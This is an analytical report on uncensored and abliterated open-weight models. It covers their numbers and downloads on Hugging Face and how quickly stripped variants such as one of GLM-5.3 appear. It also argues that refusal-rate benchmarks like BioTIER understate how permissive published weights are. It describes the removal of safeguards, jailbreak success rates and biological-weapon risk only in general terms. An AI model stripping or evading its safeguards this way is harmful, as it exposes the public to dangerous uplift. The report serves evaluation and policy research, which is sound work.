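This growth would have been hard to predict from earlier data. The count in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* ended on 9 September 2025, two months before the tool appeared. At that point the rate of new uncensored models seemed to be levelling off, which Sokhansanj attributed to a shortage of notable new official releases.

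### Why the counts differ

Other counts range from under 5,000 to more than 11,000. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026), a report for the security vendor Alice, put the number at over 4,800 in March. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported more than 6,500 in July.

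| Source | Date of the count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Published August 2025 | Models inferred to lack safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories matching a broad list of keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets published since January 2024 | 12,360 |
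| Orr | March 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated" | Over 4,800 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three related tags | Over 6,500 |

Much of the variation comes from the search terms. A search for "abliterated" misses models that someone retrained to answer everything. Sokhansanj's much wider list, which included "jailbreak" and "unlock", probably matched some models whose refusals nobody had changed.

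Copies also make a large difference. The 10a Labs total is 12,360 counting every repository but 3,471 counting only originals. Even the smaller number may include duplicates, because the researchers did not check whether any two repositories held identical weights.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* mapped how 17,104 models descended from one another and from various datasets, then used known uncensored models to infer which others lacked safeguards. This produced a list of 11,598 models. A manual check found that all 84 models in a random sample from the list were uncensored, which implies with 95% confidence that at least 96% of the list met the study's definition.

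That definition is broader than the one used here, however, because it covers any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had them. The most downloaded model in the study, with over 19 million downloads, is a pretrained checkpoint that Mistral AI published in that form, so it is not a derivative.

The 10a Labs survey also left out everything published before 2024, whereas Sokhansanj's data went back to 2023. The tenfold rise that NPR reported partly reflects a change in how uncensored models are made. Abliteration was new in 2024, and until then people who wanted an uncensored model had mostly made one by retraining. The counterterrorism centre NCITE found that abliterated models now outnumber those made in other ways, so the total number of uncensored models has probably grown less than tenfold.

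Testing every model would avoid relying on labels, but it is impractical. Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models in June 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* estimates that each takes at least ten minutes to install, so installing them one after another would take more than thirteen years.

The count of originals is a better guide to how many different altered versions exist, while the count of all repositories gives a better idea of how easily someone could come across one.

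### Downloads

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the 8,608 repositories, though 837 of them had no download figure. Five accounts accounted for 60.6% of these downloads, ten for 76.8% and twenty for 85.8%. The article's abstract attributes the 60.6% to "the top 5% of providers", but this must be a mistake. The top 5% of the study's 1,303 accounts would be about 65 accounts, and the top 20 alone had 85.8% of downloads.

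Quantised copies made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, a surprisingly small share. The split is approximate because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled models as uncompressed. Still, the thousands of compressed copies seem to serve more as backups than as the files people usually download.

Orr reports Alice's total as more than 3.5 million cumulative downloads for the 4,800 or so models tagged "abliterated". This is about a twelfth of Sokhansanj's figure, although Alice's count was made six months later. The narrower label may explain most of the gap, since it excludes older models made by retraining. The two totals may also use different download figures, because Hugging Face publishes one for the past month and one for all time, and Orr does not explain how Alice arrived at its total.

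### What counts as a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts each request for a particular file as a download, usually a small settings file that comes with the model. Requests for information about the file count even if the file isn't fetched, so a script that checks for updates can add to the total without copying any weights.

Download counts include repeat downloads. A rented server that is reset each morning may download the same model every day. Three such servers would add 1,095 downloads in a year, the same number as 1,095 people downloading the model once each.

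Hugging Face counts downloads differently for GGUF, a common format for quantised copies. It counts each file separately, and a repository often holds the same model at several levels of compression. Someone who downloads a repository with ten GGUF files adds ten to the count, though Hugging Face says most users download only one file.

Even the all-time download figure can fall from one day to the next for some models, according to a user who recorded the totals daily and reported the drops in a post on the company's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. This suggests that the site sometimes revises its counts, so a study should give the date it collected them.

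The totals also leave out copies that people pass on to colleagues or get from other sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that 33% of the models it identified had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, a program with its own model library, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

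None of these figures identifies users or their purposes. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and nobody can observe what someone asks a model on their own computer, so the download totals cannot show how many people want help with biological or chemical weapons or whether anyone has received it. 10a Labs judged 25% of the GitHub applications to be explicitly malicious, mostly because of functions such as hacking, fraud and writing malware, but it did not report a category for biology or chemistry.

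### Comparison with official releases

When Sokhansanj collected the data, the uncensored repositories with download figures had 43.1 million downloads in total, only about 12% more than a single official model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million. These repositories made up roughly 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, although that total includes image, speech and other kinds of model.

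This comparison is rough because automated requests may not inflate both figures equally. Companies and researchers often build popular official models into software that downloads them repeatedly. If they do this less with uncensored models, those models' share of users is larger than their share of downloads.

A proper denominator would cover all official releases over the same period and count downloads the same way. The data for this seem to exist. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses monthly figures that Hugging Face supplied for six leading developers, including Meta, Google and DeepSeek, from November 2023 to July 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses the site's full download history since June 2020, with duplicates removed, and records which models derive from which. Combining such data with a list of uncensored models would give their share of downloads, but no one appears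 to have published that figure.

A small share of downloads would not make uncensored models hard to get, because a user needs to find only one. Download counts are therefore better evidence of demand than of availability.

### How soon a stripped variant appears

No study seems to have measured across many models how soon after release open-weight models lose their safeguards, though people often say it happens within days. Sokhansanj noticed that uncensored models became more numerous after major releases, but the monthly data could not show whether the first ones appeared two days or three weeks later.

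The best-dated case is GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion parameters. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported its announcement on 14 August, when Z.ai was giving access only to selected security partners. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. If the two weeks began with the announcement, the weights came out around 28 August.

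A start-up launched a modified version and said it had removed the refusals. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, dates the launch to Monday 31 August. That was 17 days after the announcement and perhaps only three days after the weights became available. The company says the model kept its reasoning and programming abilities, but the report mentions no independent test of this.

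A downloadable uncensored version of GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed it in early October but does not give the upload date.

GLM-5.3 may not be typical, because its skill at cyberattacks had attracted attention before the weights came out and the start-up had a commercial reason to move quickly. Uncensored derivatives of a less well-known model of the same size might appear later or not at all.

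*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a summary of research by Anthropic, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That is far more than the $5 or less that Arditi and colleagues estimated for a 70-billion-parameter model, but a small company could easily afford it.

Anthropic's tests on cyberattacks suggest that many people would not have needed a version with the safeguards removed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the official release's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Stokel-Walker reports that in a separate set of tests, after Anthropic had removed the safeguards, the model complied with every harmful request. Neither result shows how the model responds to dangerous questions about biology or chemistry.

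NPR reports that the automated tool can remove a small model's refusals in a few minutes, so a stripped variant could appear on the day of release. The account that covered 72 model families in 79 days shows how quickly one person can work through a backlog, but not how soon each variant followed the official release.

The claim that derivatives appear "within days" is therefore plausible for popular small models and was probably true of one very large model, but it is less reliable as a general rule. FAR.AI's researchers, for example, retrained the 405-billion-parameter Llama model but could not make a good edited version of it.

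The first uncensored version of a model may work poorly. A crude edit might appear within a day, while a version that answers well might take a week and a quantised copy for ordinary computers even longer. Hugging Face shows when each repository went online, so researchers could measure these delays separately, but they would need to test the models to know when the first good one appeared.

### Hardware

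A downloaded model is useful only to someone who can run it. The memory needed for the weights is roughly

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

The most common size among the uncensored models Sokhansanj studied was 8.1 billion parameters. A model of that size needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, which a good gaming graphics card can provide. At 4 bits per parameter it needs about 4 gigabytes, and some models compressed this far can run on a phone. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of the repositories held models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters.

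GLM-5.3's weights take up 640 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 160 at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version would fill two 80-gigabyte data-centre processors and leave no room for the model's working memory. Few people own such equipment, so most people who download an uncensored variant of this size may be unable to run it.

Most uncensored models are small, and in FAR.AI's tests small models answered fewer hazardous biology and chemistry questions correctly than large ones from the same family. The thousands of repositories are therefore a poor measure of how many people can use a highly capable uncensored model.

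### Commercial hosting

Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) explains that the start-up that modified GLM-5.3 runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an API. It does not offer the weights for download. Customers need only an internet connection and a way to pay, because the company covers the cost of the processors and the technical work.

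10a Labs describes another company that charges only 20 cents per million input tokens for an uncensored model. The company had commissioned a stripped variant from a hobbyist, and other people then made 73 copies of it on Hugging Face.

In October 2025, hosted uncensored models were still rare on mainstream services such as OpenRouter, but specialised websites were already using them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examined 188 web-based AI applications from seven directories and found 52 that ran on uncensored models. Their uses included erotic role-play, hacking and writing malicious code. One application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users.

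Download counts miss nearly all of this use, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Hosting could grow while downloads fall if people stopped running models at home.

A hosted model is easier to control than a downloaded one because the company hosting it can add system-level safeguards and check customers' identities. The start-up selling the stripped GLM-5.3 says its models will not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to 商傳媒. An evaluator who tests such a service therefore measures the altered weights together with the company's own rules.

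### Hugging Face's policy

It is unclear how Hugging Face's rules apply to uncensored models. Stokel-Walker reports that the site's policy explicitly prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model whose refusals have been removed was not necessarily designed for any of these purposes.

Hugging Face's policy also requires anyone uploading a model to first take steps to reduce the risk that others will use it to produce child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. The policy is dated 10 April 2025 in ConductAtlas' archive, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which records no later change in captures up to October 2026. A model advertised for planning biological attacks might well breach the pro-terror clause, but it is less clear whether a general-purpose uncensored model that could answer the same questions would.

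*Consiglieres in the Shadow* treats uploading an uncensored model as a breach of the policy in itself, but the journalist Stokel-Walker considers that an open question. His reading fits better with the thousands of openly labelled uncensored models that remain on the site.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes several options short of deleting a high-risk model: making it less visible, requiring users to request access, making it private or disabling access to it. The company can also suspend an account. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, it does little screening in advance and steps in when users report a model.

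The clearest recent example of enforcement came in early October 2026, when Hugging Face removed a stripped GLM-5.3 that its publisher had explicitly advertised for offensive cyber operations. When Stokel-Walker wrote about it on 11 November, the same publisher still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site, available to users who accepted certain conditions. Other accounts were also advertising models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

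The wording of the advertisement may have led to the removal, but one unexplained case is too little evidence of a policy. If removals do depend on wording, a publisher could keep the same weights online by describing them more blandly. Such a rule might discourage open promotion of misuse without much reducing the supply of uncensored models.

### Why removing a repository seldom removes the model

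Deleting a repository stops new downloads from that page but does not affect files already saved or copies on other accounts and sites. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says more generally that the ability to withdraw a model is permanently lost once its weights are public.

One of the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, where it had published 936 of them. 10a Labs says copies of these remain elsewhere, but doesn't report how many can still be found. The claim is plausible for popular models and less certain for obscure ones, which nobody else may have saved.

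Users sometimes prepare for platforms to remove models. After the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models depicting real people, its users organised to save the models by uploading them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The developer of the automated tool for removing refusals told NPR that he is working to keep it available if platforms take down abliterated models.

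Copying is concentrated in a few large accounts, and 10a Labs argues that platforms would reduce availability more by acting against these accounts than against individual makers. This could make uncensored models less convenient to find and run, particularly for people who rely on ready-made quantised copies. These accounts also convert many ordinary models, so closing them would affect legitimate users.

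Removing stripped variants would still leave the official release online, and anyone with the right tool could download it and make a new variant, within minutes if the model is small. Removal may work better for very large models, since fewer people can alter, store and run them. But the company that sells access to a stripped GLM-5.3 keeps the weights on its own servers, where Hugging Face cannot delete them.

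## Does testing only the published release understate permissiveness?

Testing only the official release understates how permissive a model's published weights can be, because it doesn't count dangerous requests that the official release refuses but an uncensored or abliterated version would answer. The error can be as large as the official release's refusal rate. In BioTIER, that is up to 47.1 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b but no more than 5.6 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The official release's score is probably close to correct as a description of how the model treats ordinary users.

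### The argument premise by premise

The case for counting stripped variants has five premises:

1. People with the weights can alter a model so that it refuses less.
2. People who can't do this themselves can obtain a version that someone else has altered.
3. Altered versions answer more dangerous requests than the official release does.
4. Their answers remain about as accurate and useful.
5. People who intend harm would use them.

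Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that testing only the official release understates permissiveness, which here means only willingness to answer. To show danger, one would also have to show that the answers are competent and that people would misuse them.

The evidence that people can alter the weights is very strong, since OpenAI, FAR.AI and many hobbyists have done it. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimates that current protections withstand only a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining at most. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an online essay, adds that there is no evidence that future training methods will hold up better. That claim is slightly too strong, because models trained on extended refusals still refused most harmful requests after abliteration. However, that experiment did not show that they would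 resist retraining.

Uncensored and abliterated versions of small models are easy to obtain because Hugging Face lists thousands of them. Access to the largest models is more limited. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. A ready-made version removes the need for expertise but not for hardware. A paid hosting service removes both needs, though it can block requests.

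There is also good evidence that altered versions answer more requests. In FAR.AI's study, six edited models answered at least 98% of dangerous biology and chemistry requests. FAR.AI edited those models itself, and they are now about two years old. Community-made variants answered most requests in tests of general harmful content, but no published study appears to have given them an expert-written biology test.

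The evidence on whether edited models remain competent is weaker. Editing barely changes their scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, which suggests that the models keep the knowledge. Researchers have tested much less whether edited models can write a correct laboratory procedure.

Evidence about who would use these models is the weakest. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended a tool for removing refusals. These are anecdotes, and neither concerns biology. Casper offers a closer parallel from another field, noting that people who make child sexual abuse images prefer open models because they can run them offline with little moderation. But making an image is far easier than making a biological weapon.

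*Beyond the Binary* (2026), an article on the governance of open-weight AI, notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of these models and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is still weak evidence of safety. If variants with refusals removed made attacks easy and many people wanted to attack, we might have expected some attacks by now. But capable open-weight models are recent, and very few people may want to attempt a biological attack.

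In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000, so his total requires a chance of about 0.33% or a deadlier pandemic.

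One reader objected that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive methods. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that even a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support a probability as low as his. His estimate depends heavily on the number of potential bioterrorists, for which nobody has a reliable figure.

### How large can the understatement be?

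The understatement is the difference between two compliance rates:

understatement = compliance rate of the stripped variant − compliance rate of the official release

BioTIER counts every response as either an answer or a refusal, so a model's compliance rate is 100% minus its refusal rate. Substituting this into the formula gives:

understatement = refusal rate of the official release − refusal rate of the stripped variant

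A stripped variant cannot refuse less than 0% of the requests. The understatement therefore cannot exceed the refusal rate of the official release.

The table applies this to four official releases that Marshall and colleagues tested on BioTIER's 398 high-risk biology requests. The last column shows how much testing only the official release would understate permissiveness if a stripped variant still refused 5% of the requests.

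| Official release | Refusal rate, and so the maximum understatement | Equivalent number of requests | Understatement if the variant refused 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.1 points | 187 | 42.1 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.1 points | 148 | 32.1 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.4 points | 133 | 28.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6 points | 22 | 0.6 points |

These figures are only bounds, because no published study appears to have run BioTIER on a stripped version of any of these models. From the published data, we can conclude only that a stripped version of gpt-oss-120b could answer between 52.9% and 100% of the requests. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the range is 94.4% to 100%.

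The bottom of each range is the share of requests that the official release already answers, which is why CAISI calls its own results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound. Testing one stripped variant raises that lower bound but leaves the upper bound at 100%. If an evaluator strips a model of its refusals and it answers 90% of the requests, someone with a better method might get 95%. So Tse and colleagues are not quite right that tests with altered weights give tighter upper bounds on what a model can do.

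A poorly done alteration can make a model answer less often, as FAR.AI found when it retrained the smallest Qwen 2.5 model. This doesn't make the weights less permissive, because users can still run the official release.

The maximum understatement also depends on the test. Based on Reflection AI's run of BioTIER, it would be 61.3 points for gpt-oss-120b and 77.1 for Muse Glimmer. The more an official release refuses, the less evaluators can learn from its score about what its weights could do, so they should be most cautious about the open-weight models that refuse most.

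The maximum understatement also varies by topic. On the topic where every open-weight model answered all twelve of BioTIER's requests, testing the official releases did not understate permissiveness, because there were no refusals to remove.

### What happens to the refusal ranking?

If every stripped variant answers nearly everything, refusal scores no longer distinguish open-weight models from one another. In FAR.AI's tests of six models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, the published versions answered between 0% and 43% of the dangerous biology requests, while the stripped variants answered between 98% and 100%.

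After editing, the models' accuracy on the related biology questions still ranged from 74% to 84%, so differences in knowledge accounted for most of the remaining difference in effective dangerous capability (accuracy multiplied by compliance).

The order of newer models could change in the same way. GLM-5.2 refused more of BioTIER's dangerous requests than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a refusal ranking makes it look safer. But if somebody removed the refusals from both models, GLM-5.2 could become the greater concern, because CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

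CAISI's science tests don't settle whether testing only the published release understates permissiveness. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on olympiad questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73.5%, with a margin of error of about three points on each score. Their scores on graduate-level science questions, 91.4% and 90.4%, were also too close to separate. Ranking the models by these scores instead of by refusals would produce a near-tie. Ranking versions with refusals removed by biological danger would require harder tests that focus on biology.

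Removing refusals would sometimes leave the models in the same order, but for a different reason. In BioTIER, gpt-oss-120b looks safer than Kimi K2.6 because it refuses more. With refusals removed from both, it would probably still look safer because it is less capable. It scores 140.8 on an index of general capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, while Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6.

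Some differences in the ranking would remain if some models kept more of their refusals than others after modification. The 20 community-made models in Sokhansanj's study varied considerably in how many harmful requests they answered, and developers may find ways to make refusals harder to remove. FAR.AI's result covers only two model families, neither of which had protection against refusal removal.

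### What does a stripped variant add?

A stripped variant may answer many requests that its own official release refused and still add little to what people can already get elsewhere. The official release of DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 high-risk requests, so stripped variants of all other models combined could add at most the remaining 19.

Someone willing to try all 52 models in the test could get at most ten more requests answered by also using stripped variants. Nine of those ten belong to the set on catastrophic harm, so they may be the requests for which removing refusals matters most, although BioTIER did not test whether any model could answer them correctly.

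Counting answers also doesn't measure their quality. A stripped variant matters most when the original model is more knowledgeable than the permissive ones but refuses more requests. Suppose a model called Finch answers 95 of 100 dangerous requests and gets 60% of its answers right, while a more capable model called Crane answers only 50 but gets 80% right.

A user could ask Crane first, then ask Finch whatever Crane refuses. Crane would give 40 correct answers. Finch would answer between 45 and 50 of the remaining requests and get 27 to 30 right, for a total of 67 to 70. If somebody removed Crane's refusals and its accuracy stayed at 80%, Crane alone would give 80 correct answers. That is 10 to 13 more than the two models would give together, with at most five more requests answered.

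Beam has strong knowledge of dangerous pathogens and a high refusal rate, so it resembles Crane more than most real models do. A stripped version of Beam could therefore add more than a stripped version of DeepSeek-V3.1, though neither would add many answered requests.

Some developers justify a release by pointing to other available models. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological weapons risk as "Limited" because it found that Beam added nothing material to what existing open models offer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* makes a similar case for a Meta model, which performed no better on chemical and biological tests than comparable open models.

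Such comparisons are useful only if refusals don't affect the scores, since a strict model can seem to add nothing merely because it declined the questions. Even a sound comparison can miss the gradual build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

### Can an open-weight model replace a closed one?

The leading closed models refuse many more dangerous biology requests than the open ones, and only their developers can alter the models to remove those refusals. How much protection this gives depends on how much capability a person loses by switching to an open-weight model.

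Epoch AI most recently estimated, in May 2026, that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months overall. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. It then averaged the time between each day and that earlier date.

This rule favors open models, because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resampled results. When the researchers required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

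Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer, including one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a later one for cybersecurity listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Subject | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity skill of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
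| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity skill of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

None of these estimates measures biology or chemistry. Epoch AI also says its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter article, adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. Four months is therefore best treated as the low end.

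The lag is longer for someone using a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. Most uncensored and abliterated versions are small, so the lag for a typical home user may be closer to a year than to four months.

Even a year may not be very reassuring. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index, about 8 points below the open-weight Kimi K2.6. This suggests that a lack of general capability no longer keeps open models below the level at which Anthropic could not rule out such help. It doesn't show that Kimi K2.6 could provide that help, since the index measures general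 ability and Anthropic was expressing uncertainty.

SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open models are freely available. This is persuasive for anything a leading model could do a year ago, but less so for the newest abilities, because safeguards on closed models can restrict access to them for several months. That delay could give governments and laboratories time to prepare, but only if they know which abilities are about to become widely available.

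### Most people use the official release

A defender of current tests could reply that evaluators should test the models people actually use. Uncensored models make up a small share of downloads, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users will probably lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards.

For typical use, this objection is right. Suppose that 1% of dangerous biology requests to gpt-oss-120b went to stripped variants that answered everything. The average compliance rate across all versions would be:

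0.99 × 52.9% + 0.01 × 100% = 53.4%

Testing only the official release would then understate average permissiveness by half a percentage point. The true share is unknown, but it is probably higher among people with dangerous requests than among users in general, because they have more reason to look for a model that won't refuse.

However, an average is a poor guide to a rare but severe harm. If one person in a million wants help with a biological weapon, testing the version that everyone else uses shows little about what help that person can get. Both figures are still worth knowing.

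### Inconvenience deters some people

Removing refusals, or finding a model without them, takes some effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that taking models down from hosting sites creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Someone acting on impulse may well give up when the official release refuses.

Removing a model's refusals has become easier. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the security company Alice, told NPR that it used to take a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. That claim is plausible for small models but not for the largest ones.

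The inconvenience of getting an uncensored model should also matter less for biological weapons than for many other harms. A person who could obtain a pathogen, grow it and keep it alive is unlikely to give up because finding and installing a model takes an afternoon. The cost of hardware could still stop such a person from running the most capable models, so evaluators should consider a model's size.

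### Do developers deserve the credit or the blame?

Publishing refusal scores rewards developers who invest in safety training. Marshall and colleagues report refusals of dangerous requests alongside answers to harmless ones, partly to encourage developers to make models that do well on both. If evaluators published only the scores of uncensored and abliterated variants, nearly every open-weight model would look equally permissive, and developers would gain little by training their models to refuse.

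This is a good reason to keep testing official releases. But a refusal that someone can easily remove scores the same as one that would survive tampering, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model doesn't raise its refusal score.

Few developers currently show how well their protections hold up against tampering. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

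A developer might also object that third parties made the stripped variants. It seems unfair to mark down a company for a stranger's changes to its model, perhaps made in breach of its usage policy. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

Evaluators can describe what is available without settling that question. Someone testing a lock can report how easily a burglar could open it without blaming the manufacturer for burglaries. Developers also know before release that people will alter their models and that nobody can recall the weights.

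At least one developer, Z.AI, accepts this standard in principle. Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend unrestricted release only when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the official model and its possible uncensored or maliciously retrained versions. They would also treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, since its developer cannot control how people use it. According to The Next Web, Z.AI had not published a safety framework for GLM-5.2 when it released the model, so its practice has not always matched this advice.

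### Closed models can be jailbroken

Published scores can also understate how permissive closed models are. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The same arithmetic applies to closed models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.0% of BioTIER's high-risk requests in July. If a jailbreak always worked, testing the model without it would understate permissiveness by 95 percentage points, about twice the maximum for gpt-oss-120b. Comparing a stripped open-weight model with a closed model that nobody has tried to jailbreak would therefore be unfair to the open one.

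A closed model's provider can block a jailbreak for everyone at once, whereas a stripped variant of an open-weight model keeps working on every computer that has a copy. Google's changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro show how much stricter a provider can make a model within weeks. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models.

A fair comparison would involve trying to get past the safeguards of both open and closed models and recording how much effort it took. The difference between them would probably be smaller than their published refusal rates suggest if good jailbreaks were easy to find, and larger if providers blocked them quickly.

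### Who disagrees, and about what?

Most researchers who have addressed the question directly want tests of altered models. Bengio and colleagues call for testing beyond the methods used for closed models, because people can retrain open ones and remove their protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing the worst case requires analysing the harm a model could do after malicious retraining, which goes further than testing permissiveness.

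Defenders of unrestricted models generally don't deny that these models answer more requests. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool for removing refusals, considers this a benefit. He told NPR that AI models are tools, comparable to search engines, and that a very small group of companies now decides what they may output. He fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

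Weidmann's argument is about who should decide what a model answers, so it is not an objection to measuring stripped variants. Unrestricted models also have legitimate uses. Schwartz mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter of the counterterrorism centre NCITE says police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. A high compliance rate does not mean that most of a model's users are dangerous.

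Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders because a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital needs longer. Their dispute is mainly about cyberattacks. The case for openness may be weaker in biology, where defenders may need new vaccines or equipment, not just a software update.

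Greenblatt's less common view is that releasing open-weight models with dangerous biological abilities would probably do more good than harm, even though he expects them to cause many deaths. He thinks they help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, which could reduce the larger risk of people losing control of AI. He does not campaign for such releases, and he thinks they would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research.

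In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, he applied this reasoning to gpt-oss-120b, guessing that its release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation but save more lives in the long term. He thought the toll would have been higher if OpenAI were the only developer releasing such models, but people can already use others.

A reader of Greenblatt's earlier essay questioned the benefits, saying that safety researchers mostly use small open models and had hardly used the largest DeepSeek ones. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to somewhat larger ones. If the reader is right, developers could keep much of the research benefit by publishing only their smaller models, which also tend to know less about hazardous biology and chemistry.

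## How could evaluators include derivatives in a comparison?

Evaluators could report two sets of results for each open-weight model, one for the official release and one for a variant with refusals removed, which they would make themselves and keep private. For each version, they would report the compliance rate and the accuracy of the answers separately. They could then test a few popular uncensored models to see whether the private variant resembles what people can download.

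### Five designs

Evaluators could take derivatives into account in at least four other ways. The table compares all five by validity, cost and hazard. Validity is how well the result describes what the published weights make available. Hazard is the chance that the test itself helps someone do harm.

| Design | Validity | Cost | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official releases with a written caveat | Good for ordinary use, but gives no measurement of altered weights | Almost none | Very low |
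| Sample of widely downloaded derivatives | Good for what people can get today, but depends on the skill of the derivatives' makers | Moderate to high | Moderate, since results could direct people to particular models |
| Reference variant made and kept by the evaluator | Good for before-and-after comparison, but depends on the evaluator's skill | Moderate, or high for the largest models | Moderate, since someone could leak or steal the variant |
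| Capability score alone for open weights | Good for knowledge, but ignores any refusals that are hard to remove | Low | Low |
| Separate scores for the official release and a stripped variant | Good for both ordinary use and altered weights | Highest | Same as for the variant tested |

A caveat takes little effort to add, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 already has one. But it leaves the ranking unchanged, so readers can easily overlook it. Evaluators could improve it with no extra work by printing a range beside each open-weight score, such as 52.9% to 100% compliance for gpt-oss-120b on BioTIER's high-risk requests.

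Sampling derivatives gives direct evidence of what is in circulation, but a badly made derivative can make a model's weights look less permissive than they are. Developers also can't use this design before publishing a model, because no derivatives exist yet.

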